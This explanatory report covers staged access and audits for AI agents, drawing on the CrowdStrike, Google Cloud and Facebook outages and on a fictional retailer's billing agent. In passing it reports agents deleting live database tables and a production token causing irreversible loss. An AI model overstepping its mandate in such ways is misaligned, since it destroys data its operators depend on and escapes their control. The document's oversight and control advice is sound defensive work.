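Staged release means making a change or granting access in a small part of the system first, and expanding it only if nothing goes wrong. Large technology companies already do this with most new software. Three of their outages happened because a change skipped the stages or an early stage did not test the faulty part.

CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon, which runs on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows machines new patterns for recognising attacks, and the machines crashed. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. New versions of Falcon itself went first to CrowdStrike's own machines and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Pattern updates had no such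 stages because they were meant to respond quickly to new threats.

The underlying fault had been dormant since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one part of the program was written for 21 input values, but another part supplied only 20. Tests and earlier updates accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program never read it. The July update required a particular value there, so the program read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. A validation tool had approved the update because it was also written for 21 values.

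Releasing the update to a few hundred machines first would probably have revealed the fault within minutes, because Falcon crashed the next time Windows reported the kind of activity that the new patterns covered. CrowdStrike could then have withdrawn the update before most customers received it. Withdrawing it later didn't repair machines that had already crashed, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of Windows sensors to come back online. CrowdStrike now releases these updates in stages, waits after each stage, and lets customers decide when to accept the updates.

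Google released new code in stages and still missed a fault in it. Ventrata, a Google customer affected by the outage of 12 June 2025, reproduces Google's report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). On 29 May, Google had added a feature to Service Control, which checks whether each request to its cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota. Google released the code region by region without trouble, because it would run only after a certain kind of policy change. On 12 June, somebody added a policy with blank fields. Google's databases copied it worldwide within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.

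If the policy had gone to one region first, with a wait before the others, that region would have failed almost at once and the others would have kept working. The code did go through a small first stage, but this didn't expose the fault because nobody had made a policy change that would run the new part. Likewise, an agent can pass an early trial that includes no disputed refunds, but the trial won't have tested how it handles them.

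Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. The new code had an off switch, which they had applied everywhere within 40 minutes, although one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google also promised to make such checks "fail open", so that requests still go through if a check breaks. That is sensible when a broken check can take thousands of customers offline, but an agent's spending cap is safer if it fails closed, so that refunds wait if the program that counts them stops working.

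Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 began during routine maintenance. According to Facebook (2021), an engineer ran a command that was supposed to assess the capacity of the network linking Facebook's data centres, but it disconnected all of them. Facebook's tool for auditing such commands should have blocked this one, but it had a bug. Facebook's address servers then withdrew themselves from the internet, as they were designed to do when they lost contact with the data centres. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022).

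If Facebook had first run the command on one link, it would presumably have lost only that link. It's hard to be sure, because the company has not published the command or the bug, and it declined to tell Communications of the ACM more about the audit tool. Facebook could also have started small with the tool, by testing it on a copy of the network with a series of commands that it should reject.

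An organisation should test its agent's limits in the same way, by trying to exceed them. In the refund example, a script with the agent's login would use test accounts to request one refund above the cap, and somebody would confirm the request failed. FINRA recommends that brokers check whether their blocks work. CrowdStrike's validation tool and Facebook's audit tool each approved a change it was supposed to catch, so the existence of a control is weak evidence that it will work when an agent makes a mistake.

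The stop also has to work when other systems fail. Facebook's engineers lost both their normal and back-up connections to the data centres, along with many of the tools they used to investigate outages. They had to travel to the buildings, where strict physical security slowed them down. Google could not post its first public notice for about an hour because its status page ran on the affected systems. An organisation should therefore be able to revoke an agent's access from an account and a network that the agent can't reach.

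### Four stages of access for an agent

The same method can govern an agent's access. The table shows one possible set of stages for the refund agent, and the numbers would change with the volume and risk of the work.

| Stage | Entry conditions | Signals to watch | Grounds for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Credential search and connection tests complete; login cannot write | Attempts to write; reading unrelated data; use of decoy credentials | Use of any credential that nobody gave it |
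| Propose without acting | 100 read-only tasks with no attempt to exceed the mandate | Proposals that staff correct or refuse; time spent on each review | A harmful proposal whose cause staff can't find and fix |
| Act on a small share | 300 proposals in a row with none harmful; caps, backups and stop tested | Every action, checked the next day; complaints; repeated attempts; caps reached | One harmful action, or one limit that fails |
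| Act widely | One month of acting, including a month-end, with no harmful action | Samples of finished work; daily totals; caps reached | A harmful action, a new model or a new tool |

At the read-only stage, going back means withdrawing the agent's access until staff understand what happened. At later stages, it usually means returning the agent to the previous stage. When a model or tool is replaced, the agent should normally go back to proposing actions, since the record of the old one may not apply to the new one.

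Most of the statistical evidence has to come from the proposing stage. The shop handles about 40 refunds a day, so if the agent proposes an answer for all of them, it reaches 300 proposals within about a week and a half of daily trading. By the calculation given earlier, 300 clean results put the rate of harmful proposals below about 1%. If the agent acts on a tenth of refunds, it handles four a day and would need 75 days to reach 300.

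Letting the agent issue a small share of refunds itself can reveal problems that its proposals can't, such as paying a refund twice when the payment system is slow to reply, or mishandling an error message. The shop should therefore check all four of those refunds and reduce the cap in proportion, to $600 a day.

Giving the agent only refunds under $20 limits the damage but leaves expensive and disputed cases untested, just as Google's rollout left part of its code untested. A random tenth of all refunds is more representative. The shop can start with small refunds, then add a random sample of larger ones, with a person approving each larger refund at first.

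At this stage, the agent's login should reach only a small part of the organisation's data and systems, such as one shop's customers or one region's servers. Limiting its share of tasks is not enough. An agent that does one task in a hundred, with a password that can delete the whole customer database, could cause as much damage in that one task as an agent that does them all.

Each stage also has to last longer than an error takes to appear. Employees notice a crashed computer within minutes, but the shop may not discover a wrong refund until it compares its accounts with the bank's at the end of the month. Because errors can go unnoticed for that long, reducing the agent's access should require less evidence than widening it. Any supervisor who suspects a problem should be able to restrict the agent to proposing refunds, whereas widening its access should require a decision by a named person.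 The shop can restrict the agent only if some employees still know how to process refunds themselves, so it should keep a few of them in practice.

A staged rollout takes longer, and CrowdStrike had a real reason to send its patterns quickly, because customers without them were exposed to new attacks. But the delay can be short. If most faults of this kind appear within minutes, running new patterns on a small group of machines for an hour would catch them and delay protection for everyone else by an hour. For an agent that processes refunds, a few weeks at an early stage mostly means that staff keep doing work they already do.

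### Where approvals belong

Many organisations instead have a person approve each action the agent proposes. Users object that this slows the work so much that the agent is hardly worth having, and that people soon approve everything without reading it. Some switch the approval prompts off, as Grigorev did.

The objection is sound when every action needs approval. If a team's agents make 2,000 tool calls a day and each approval takes ten seconds, approving them all would take more than five and a half hours a day. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, the reviewer sees about 999 harmless requests for each dangerous one, and after a few days approves them out of habit. Wang and colleagues' good results for confirmation don't answer this objection, because their user was simulated.

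It is better to reserve approvals for actions that nobody can undo. Reading a public file needs no approval, and neither does changing a record if the old version is kept and a cap limits how many records can change. If soft deletes and caps reduce the irreversible actions to five a day, a reviewer can spend five minutes on each, or 25 minutes a day. Requests are then rare enough for each to get some attention.

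This depends on knowing which actions are irreversible, and organisations can get that wrong, as with deletions through Railway's API. An auditor should perform each kind of action on test data and try to undo it. Some irreversible actions don't look like changes, such as sending a document to an outside address, which only copies it but leaves the organisation unable to get the copy back.

Using two kinds of block, as trading firms do, also helps keep the number of approvals down. According to ESMA, a trader can't override a hard block, even with another person's consent, unless the firm first reviews the limit. Soft blocks have lower thresholds and let the trader continue, preferably after an active step such as entering the order again. For the refund agent, a soft block might hold any refund above $500 until an employee types in the amount and the customer's name. A hard block would refuse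 any refund above $5,000, and an employee would have to process it outside the agent.

Another practice FINRA lists makes careless approval harder by having staff record why they released a blocked order and a supervisor separately review whether their reasons were good. A second reviewer helps only if the two judge independently. If each misses one bad request in five and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss about one in 25, but the rate stays at one in five if the second approves whatever the first approved.

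The reviewer also needs to see what the action will do. Most people learn little from a request to run a long database command, but "this will delete 1,206 customer records and no backup exists" is hard to approve by reflex. A separate program should produce this description, because an agent that has misunderstood the action will describe it wrongly.

An organisation can test whether its approvals still work by occasionally inserting a request that reviewers should refuse, set up so that approving it has no effect. If reviewers approve five out of 20 such requests, they are stopping only about three-quarters of the bad actions that reach them. The organisation should then send them fewer requests or enforce more of the limits automatically.

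## Deciding, recording and renewing the grant of access

An audit ends with a list of faults, and few organisations have time to repair them all before the agent starts work. For each open fault, the organisation can withhold access until staff have repaired it, narrow the access so that the agent can't trigger it, or let a named person accept the risk until a set date.

### Which faults block access

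OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, contains a useful measure for this choice, an agent's "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential outcome it can produce before an independent decision is required. If an agent drafts replies to customers and a person approves each one, the agent can't send a harmful reply by itself. But it has already read the customers' records, and rejecting the reply doesn't undo that.

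A fault should block access if it lets the agent complete an action that the organisation could neither undo nor withstand, as the token at PocketOS did. Narrowing the agent's access is enough when a limit outside the agent would keep any damage small or reversible. A person can accept a fault if they can describe the worst likely outcome, staff could undo that outcome, and somebody would notice the damage before it grew.

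That person should also be accountable for the loss. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio, quoted in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), argues that the business leader who approved an agent's use should be responsible for the outcome, and the head of security for the limits on the agent. If the security team accepts every risk, the managers who benefit from the agent have little reason to limit its access. The end date matters too, because an accepted fault without one becomes ordinary security debt.

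### A record that stays open

Security teams often record events, such as alerts and incidents, and close each record once somebody has dealt with the event. The fault behind the event can outlast it. Salomon and colleagues, who described the agents that deleted scratch tables, propose recording the fault itself as an "agentic posture vulnerability". The posture is the whole combination of an agent's settings, tools, credentials, network access and controls. It is a vulnerability if four conditions hold:

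1. The combination lasts longer than any single event.
2. It applies to at least one kind of task that the organisation has approved or routinely expects.
3. With the access it has, the agent could cause a serious effect, such as the loss of a live table.
4. That effect exceeds the mandate, lacks a required check beforehand, or would leave too little evidence for the organisation to trace and control what the agent did.

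The scratch-table case meets all four. Approval prompts stayed off and production logins stayed within reach until somebody changed one or the other. Debugging was routine work, the agents could delete live tables, and nothing checked a deletion before it ran. Since neither deletion did any harm, a team that tracked only events would have closed the matter. A team that recorded only that approvals were off would also have missed the danger, because that setting matters much less on a machine that can't reach production.

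At a minimum, the record lists the affected agents, logins and systems, and how long the exposure has lasted. It sets out the mandate, what the agents can do beyond it, the evidence, the change needed and who must make it. If somebody accepts the risk, the record gives their name and the date the acceptance ends. It ends with proof that the repair worked.

The life cycle follows the same order. Staff confirm that the agent can cause the effect, find every affected set-up and assign an owner, who decides whether to repair, reduce or accept the fault. After a repair, somebody retests every affected set-up before closing the record. An agent on another task could damage the same database with a different command, so blocking only the command that deleted the tables would not be enough. For this case, the paper suggests read-only access to production by default, temporary write access on request,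 and a further approval before an agent changes the structure of a live database.

Salomon and colleagues work for a security vendor and report no controlled study, but they propose tests, such as whether teams that use the record have more verified fixes and fewer recurring faults than teams that only handle alerts. They also state that this is not a new class of risk, so an organisation with a risk register could add the missing fields to it. Proof of closure is probably the most useful field to add, because a repair can look complete when it isn't, as when a team replaces a database password and the old one still works.

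### An audit at a small retailer

A fictional retailer has 60 employees, four of them developers, and takes 900 orders a day on its website. Customers keep reporting billing faults, such as discounts that apply twice, and the finance director wants a coding agent to fix them. The agent's mandate is to reproduce each fault in the test system, write a fix and submit it for review. It may not release code, change live records or move money.

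The developers plan to run the agent on one of their laptops. The lead developer spends three days searching that laptop for credentials, testing its connections to live systems, looking for unused functions and trying to restore a backup, and finds seven faults.

| Finding | Reach | Can the firm undo the damage? | Time to detection | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stored login can delete the live database and its backups | Every order on record | No | Minutes | Block |
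| The test system uses the live key for card payments | Any customer's card | Partly, through refunds | Up to a month | Block |
| A forgotten function charges every subscriber again | 3,200 subscribers | Partly, through refunds | About a day | Block |
| New code goes live without a second person's review | Every new order | Partly, through refunds | Up to a month | Narrow |
| An internal web page lists old sales tax rates | Every taxed order | Mostly, with corrected invoices | Up to three months | Narrow |
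| Logs show the agent's actions as the developer's | No direct damage | Not applicable | Not applicable | Narrow |
| The agent shares a test database with the developers | Test data | Yes, in 40 minutes | Within an hour | Accept |

The lead developer ranks the findings first by whether the firm could undo the damage, then by reach, then by time to detection. Scoring each column from one to three and multiplying the scores would have put the stored login (3 × 3 × 1 = 9) below the missing review (3 × 2 × 3 = 18), because staff would notice a missing database at once. That would have been a mistake, since noticing the deletion quickly would not bring the orders back.

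The forgotten function rules out granting the agent access, because one call to it would charge 3,200 people $45 each, or $144,000 in total. The firm could refund the money, but by then some customers would have missed other payments.

Detecting errors quickly matters most for the missing review. Suppose a faulty fix overcharges every order by 40 cents. The finance team compares charges with orders once a month, so the error could affect 27,900 orders and cost customers $11,160. Daily comparisons would reduce that to about 900 orders and $360.

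The repairs take five days. The lead developer:

- moves the agent off the laptop into an isolated container, under its own identity, with access only to the billing code and the test system;
- cancels the old database login and issues one that can't delete backups;
- gives the test system the payment company's test key and cancels the live key it had been using;
- deletes the forgotten function;
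- requires a person other than the author to approve each change before release.

The finance team starts comparing charges with orders every day. The accountant needs two weeks to correct the tax page, so the agent's container excludes the tax code until then.

On the ninth day, the lead developer tests the repairs. The old database login fails, while the new one works from a machine that is allowed to use it. A refund made in the test system appears in the payment company's test account and not in the live one. A call to the deleted function returns an error. The agent's identity tries to release a harmless change, and the system refuses. The finance director and lead developer then sign this record:

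| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Coding agent for billing faults, with the exact model and tools listed |
| Mandate | Reproduce faults in the test system and propose fixes |
| Owners | Finance director for the outcome; lead developer for the limits and for stopping the agent |
| Decision | Access granted from 22 January to 22 July, for proposals only |
| Conditions | A person reviews every change; finance compares charges daily; no tax code until the accountant has corrected the page |
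| Accepted risk | Shared test database, accepted by the lead developer until 31 March |
| Proof of closure | Scripts and results from the tests of 21 January |

### What should trigger a new audit

The record describes the agent and the systems as they were on 21 January. Any change that could make the record wrong should trigger a new audit, usually only of the part that changed.

When the model changes, the firm should repeat its tests of the agent's behaviour, because the new model may handle the same hazard differently. The list of what the credentials permit is still valid. A new tool needs checking both alone and with the tools the agent already has. For example, OpenAI's guide notes that an agent with both access to sensitive data and a way to send messages outside could leak that data. The guide also warns that a supplier's update can add write access to a read-only connection, so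 an updated tool may need the same check as a new one.

A new credential requires a check of everything it permits. If the retailer's agent can't reproduce a double charge in March, a developer may want to let it read the payment company's records. Looking up what the key to those records allows might take an hour, and might show that it can also issue refunds.

A merger justifies a full audit because it joins two sets of logins, networks and forgotten code, and the people who understood one set may leave.

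Near misses are common enough to be useful. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) for Cequence Security. Of those surveyed, 35.6% had caught a near miss before it caused material harm. An organisation should also count harmless actions that would have damaged a different target, such as the deletion of the scratch tables.

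Some changes will go unreported, such as a supplier extending what an old key can do. Because the grant has an end date, somebody will eventually check for these too.

### Why access drifts back

Even after a good audit, an agent's access tends to grow. Familusi, Manning and colleagues, in *Six security outcomes for safely building, deploying and operating AI agents*, describe how this happens on a developer's machine. The developer tires of approval prompts and permanently allows common commands. One tool requires a sign-in, another finds an existing cloud login, and a third needs a token. Each step is reasonable, but together they give the agent wide authority that no single system records.

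Incentives also favour adding permissions over removing them. Adding a permission lets someone finish their task immediately, whereas removing one has no visible benefit and may break something. According to Nandakumara, organisations intend to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Access can also outlast a project. Mascellino reports that 30% of agent pilots in the EMA survey had stopped or been paused indefinitely, and that many of these still had credentials and production access.

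A nightly script that compares the agent's current permissions with the signed record would catch much of this drift. Familusi and colleagues also suggest making registration the only way to get access, by issuing short-lived credentials only to registered agents. When a system refuses an agent's request, they want it to give the reason and the approved way to ask for more access, because a bare refusal encourages workarounds. OpenAI similarly warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users towards less governed tools.

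### What firms do now

Surveys from 2026 suggest that many firms lack the basic records for such an audit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) found that 21% of organisations kept a real-time register of their agents, 32% had records that were not real-time, 32% planned to build a register within a year, and 8% had none. The Alliance, an industry body, collected 285 responses in September and October 2025, and Strata, which sells identity software, paid for the work. In the EMA survey, 47% lacked a reliable inventory. A third survey found unknown agents at 82% of enterprises. The Alliance gathered its 418 responses, and the vendor Token Security paid for it.

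Survey figures differ on how many organisations give agents their own identities. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports that 36% of organisations gave agents a dedicated identity, 43% used shared accounts and 31% let agents act under a person's identity. The survey had 228 responses, and respondents could choose several answers. Aembit, another identity vendor, financed it and helped write the questions. In the EMA survey, 54.5% said they required and enforced unique identities for all agents. Chance alone is unlikely to explain an 18-point gap between samples of this size, so the gap probably reflects the wording of the questions and who chose to answer.

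Comparisons within one survey are more reliable, because the same people answered both questions. In the EMA survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents the least access their work required. In the survey of 1,100 decision-makers that Zorz reports, 84% said they could see how AI systems use data and other systems, but only 49% could audit every action an agent took.

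Organisations commonly approve AI agents before deploying them, but often without the security team. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, which appears to describe the EMA survey, reports that chief information or technology officers approve production deployments in 54.5% of cases, while security chiefs have that authority in 15.8% of organisations. Organisations may also approve a deployment without checking their systems first. In the survey of 1,100, 62% agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

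Most of these surveys measured a problem that their sponsors sell a remedy for, and respondents described their own employers, so the exact percentages deserve little trust. Still, several samples indicate that many organisations could not list their agents, let alone say what each one can access.

### What the frameworks require

Three documents with different scopes could serve as a checklist. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, has an entry on "excessive agency". As Salomon and colleagues summarise it, the entry names too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy as the three root causes. It recommends giving an agent only the permissions a task needs, confirming high-impact actions and checking every request. That helps a developer design an agent, but it doesn't give an organisation a process for finding its old faults.

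The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper in February 2026 that concentrates on identifying agents, authorising them and auditing their actions. It is an early draft for comment, so an auditor can't yet measure an organisation against it.

The draft Agent Baseline, by Familusi and colleagues, is the most detailed. Docker's *A new security baseline for enterprise agentic adoption* says that Docker, Snyk and Keycard created it and that its 35 controls are grouped under six outcomes: discover, constrain, authorise, observe, validate and respond. Several controls closely match the retailer's record. The organisation must block deployment until it has registered, risk-rated, tested and approved the agent. Each exception needs an accountable owner and an expiry date, and the organisation must retest the agent when the agent or its surroundings materially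 change.

However, the Baseline mainly governs the agent. None of its controls mentions unused code in the organisation's own systems or requires a check that staff can restore a backup. The retailer could therefore meet all 35 controls and still have the function that charges every subscriber again. The three companies also sell products that meet parts of the Baseline. Snyk warns that a buyer could own two such products and think the problem is solved even though nobody has tested how the agent behaves under attack.

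### Would cleaning up first take too long?

Managers may object that repairing decades of old systems would take years, while competitors already use agents. The delay is a real disadvantage. In the *Survey* (2026) by Okta, which sells identity software, 69% of 150 decision-makers said that security concerns were slowing their adoption of agents. Mitchell's *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out* (2026) reports similar findings from 250 security professionals, published by Apono, an access-control vendor.

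Delay can also make staff less careful. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes a manager at a Canadian healthcare company who uploads company information to an AI app despite understanding the risk, and who thinks blocking access doesn't work.

The same article covers a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at large companies. 87% wanted faster authorisation of AI projects, and 91% of that group also wanted more effective approval and control. Among companies that had deployed AI at speed, 46% reported security, privacy or compliance problems. Slower companies may have had these problems too, so the survey doesn't prove that speed caused them.

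The objection is convincing against a plan to repair everything first, but auditing what the agent can reach is a much smaller job. Suppose the retailer has 140 faults on its list, including the seven from the audit, and normally repairs two a week. Clearing the list would take 70 weeks, whereas dealing with the seven took nine working days, or 72 hours. If the agent saves the developers six hours a week, the firm recovers that time in 12 weeks, and it needed several of the repairs anyway.

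Narrowing access first makes the audit smaller still. Once the retailer decided to run its agent in a container, the audit no longer had to cover whatever else was on the laptop. An organisation can therefore start with the fewest permissions that let the agent do useful work, audit those, and repeat the audit each time it widens access.

This approach depends on a list of what the agent can reach, and that list can be wrong, as Railway found when an internal system accepted a credential meant for something else. The approach also leaves out faults exposed to the internet, which other people's agents may find whatever access the organisation gives its own. The organisation should repair those faults on a separate schedule.

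Agents could speed up the search, as they did for CodeWall and for the healthcare company with nine machines. Because the agent is itself a risk, the organisation can first run ordinary scanners for secrets, then give the agent a copy of the code with the secrets removed. It can also deny the agent permission to make repairs and block all its network access except to its model. A person should confirm each serious finding with a test.

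Finding faults faster doesn't speed up the repairs. If an agent lengthened the retailer's list from 140 faults to 600, clearing it at two a week would take almost six years. Agents can also do some of the repairs, as at DoorDash, but engineers still have to review them. The organisation would still need to rank the faults and start with those its agent could trigger.

Some agents hardly need an audit. Familusi and colleagues propose a risk threshold below which an agent need not register and the organisation accepts what it might do. An agent that summarises public web pages could start the same day, once the organisation has checked that it has no credentials and no route to internal systems.
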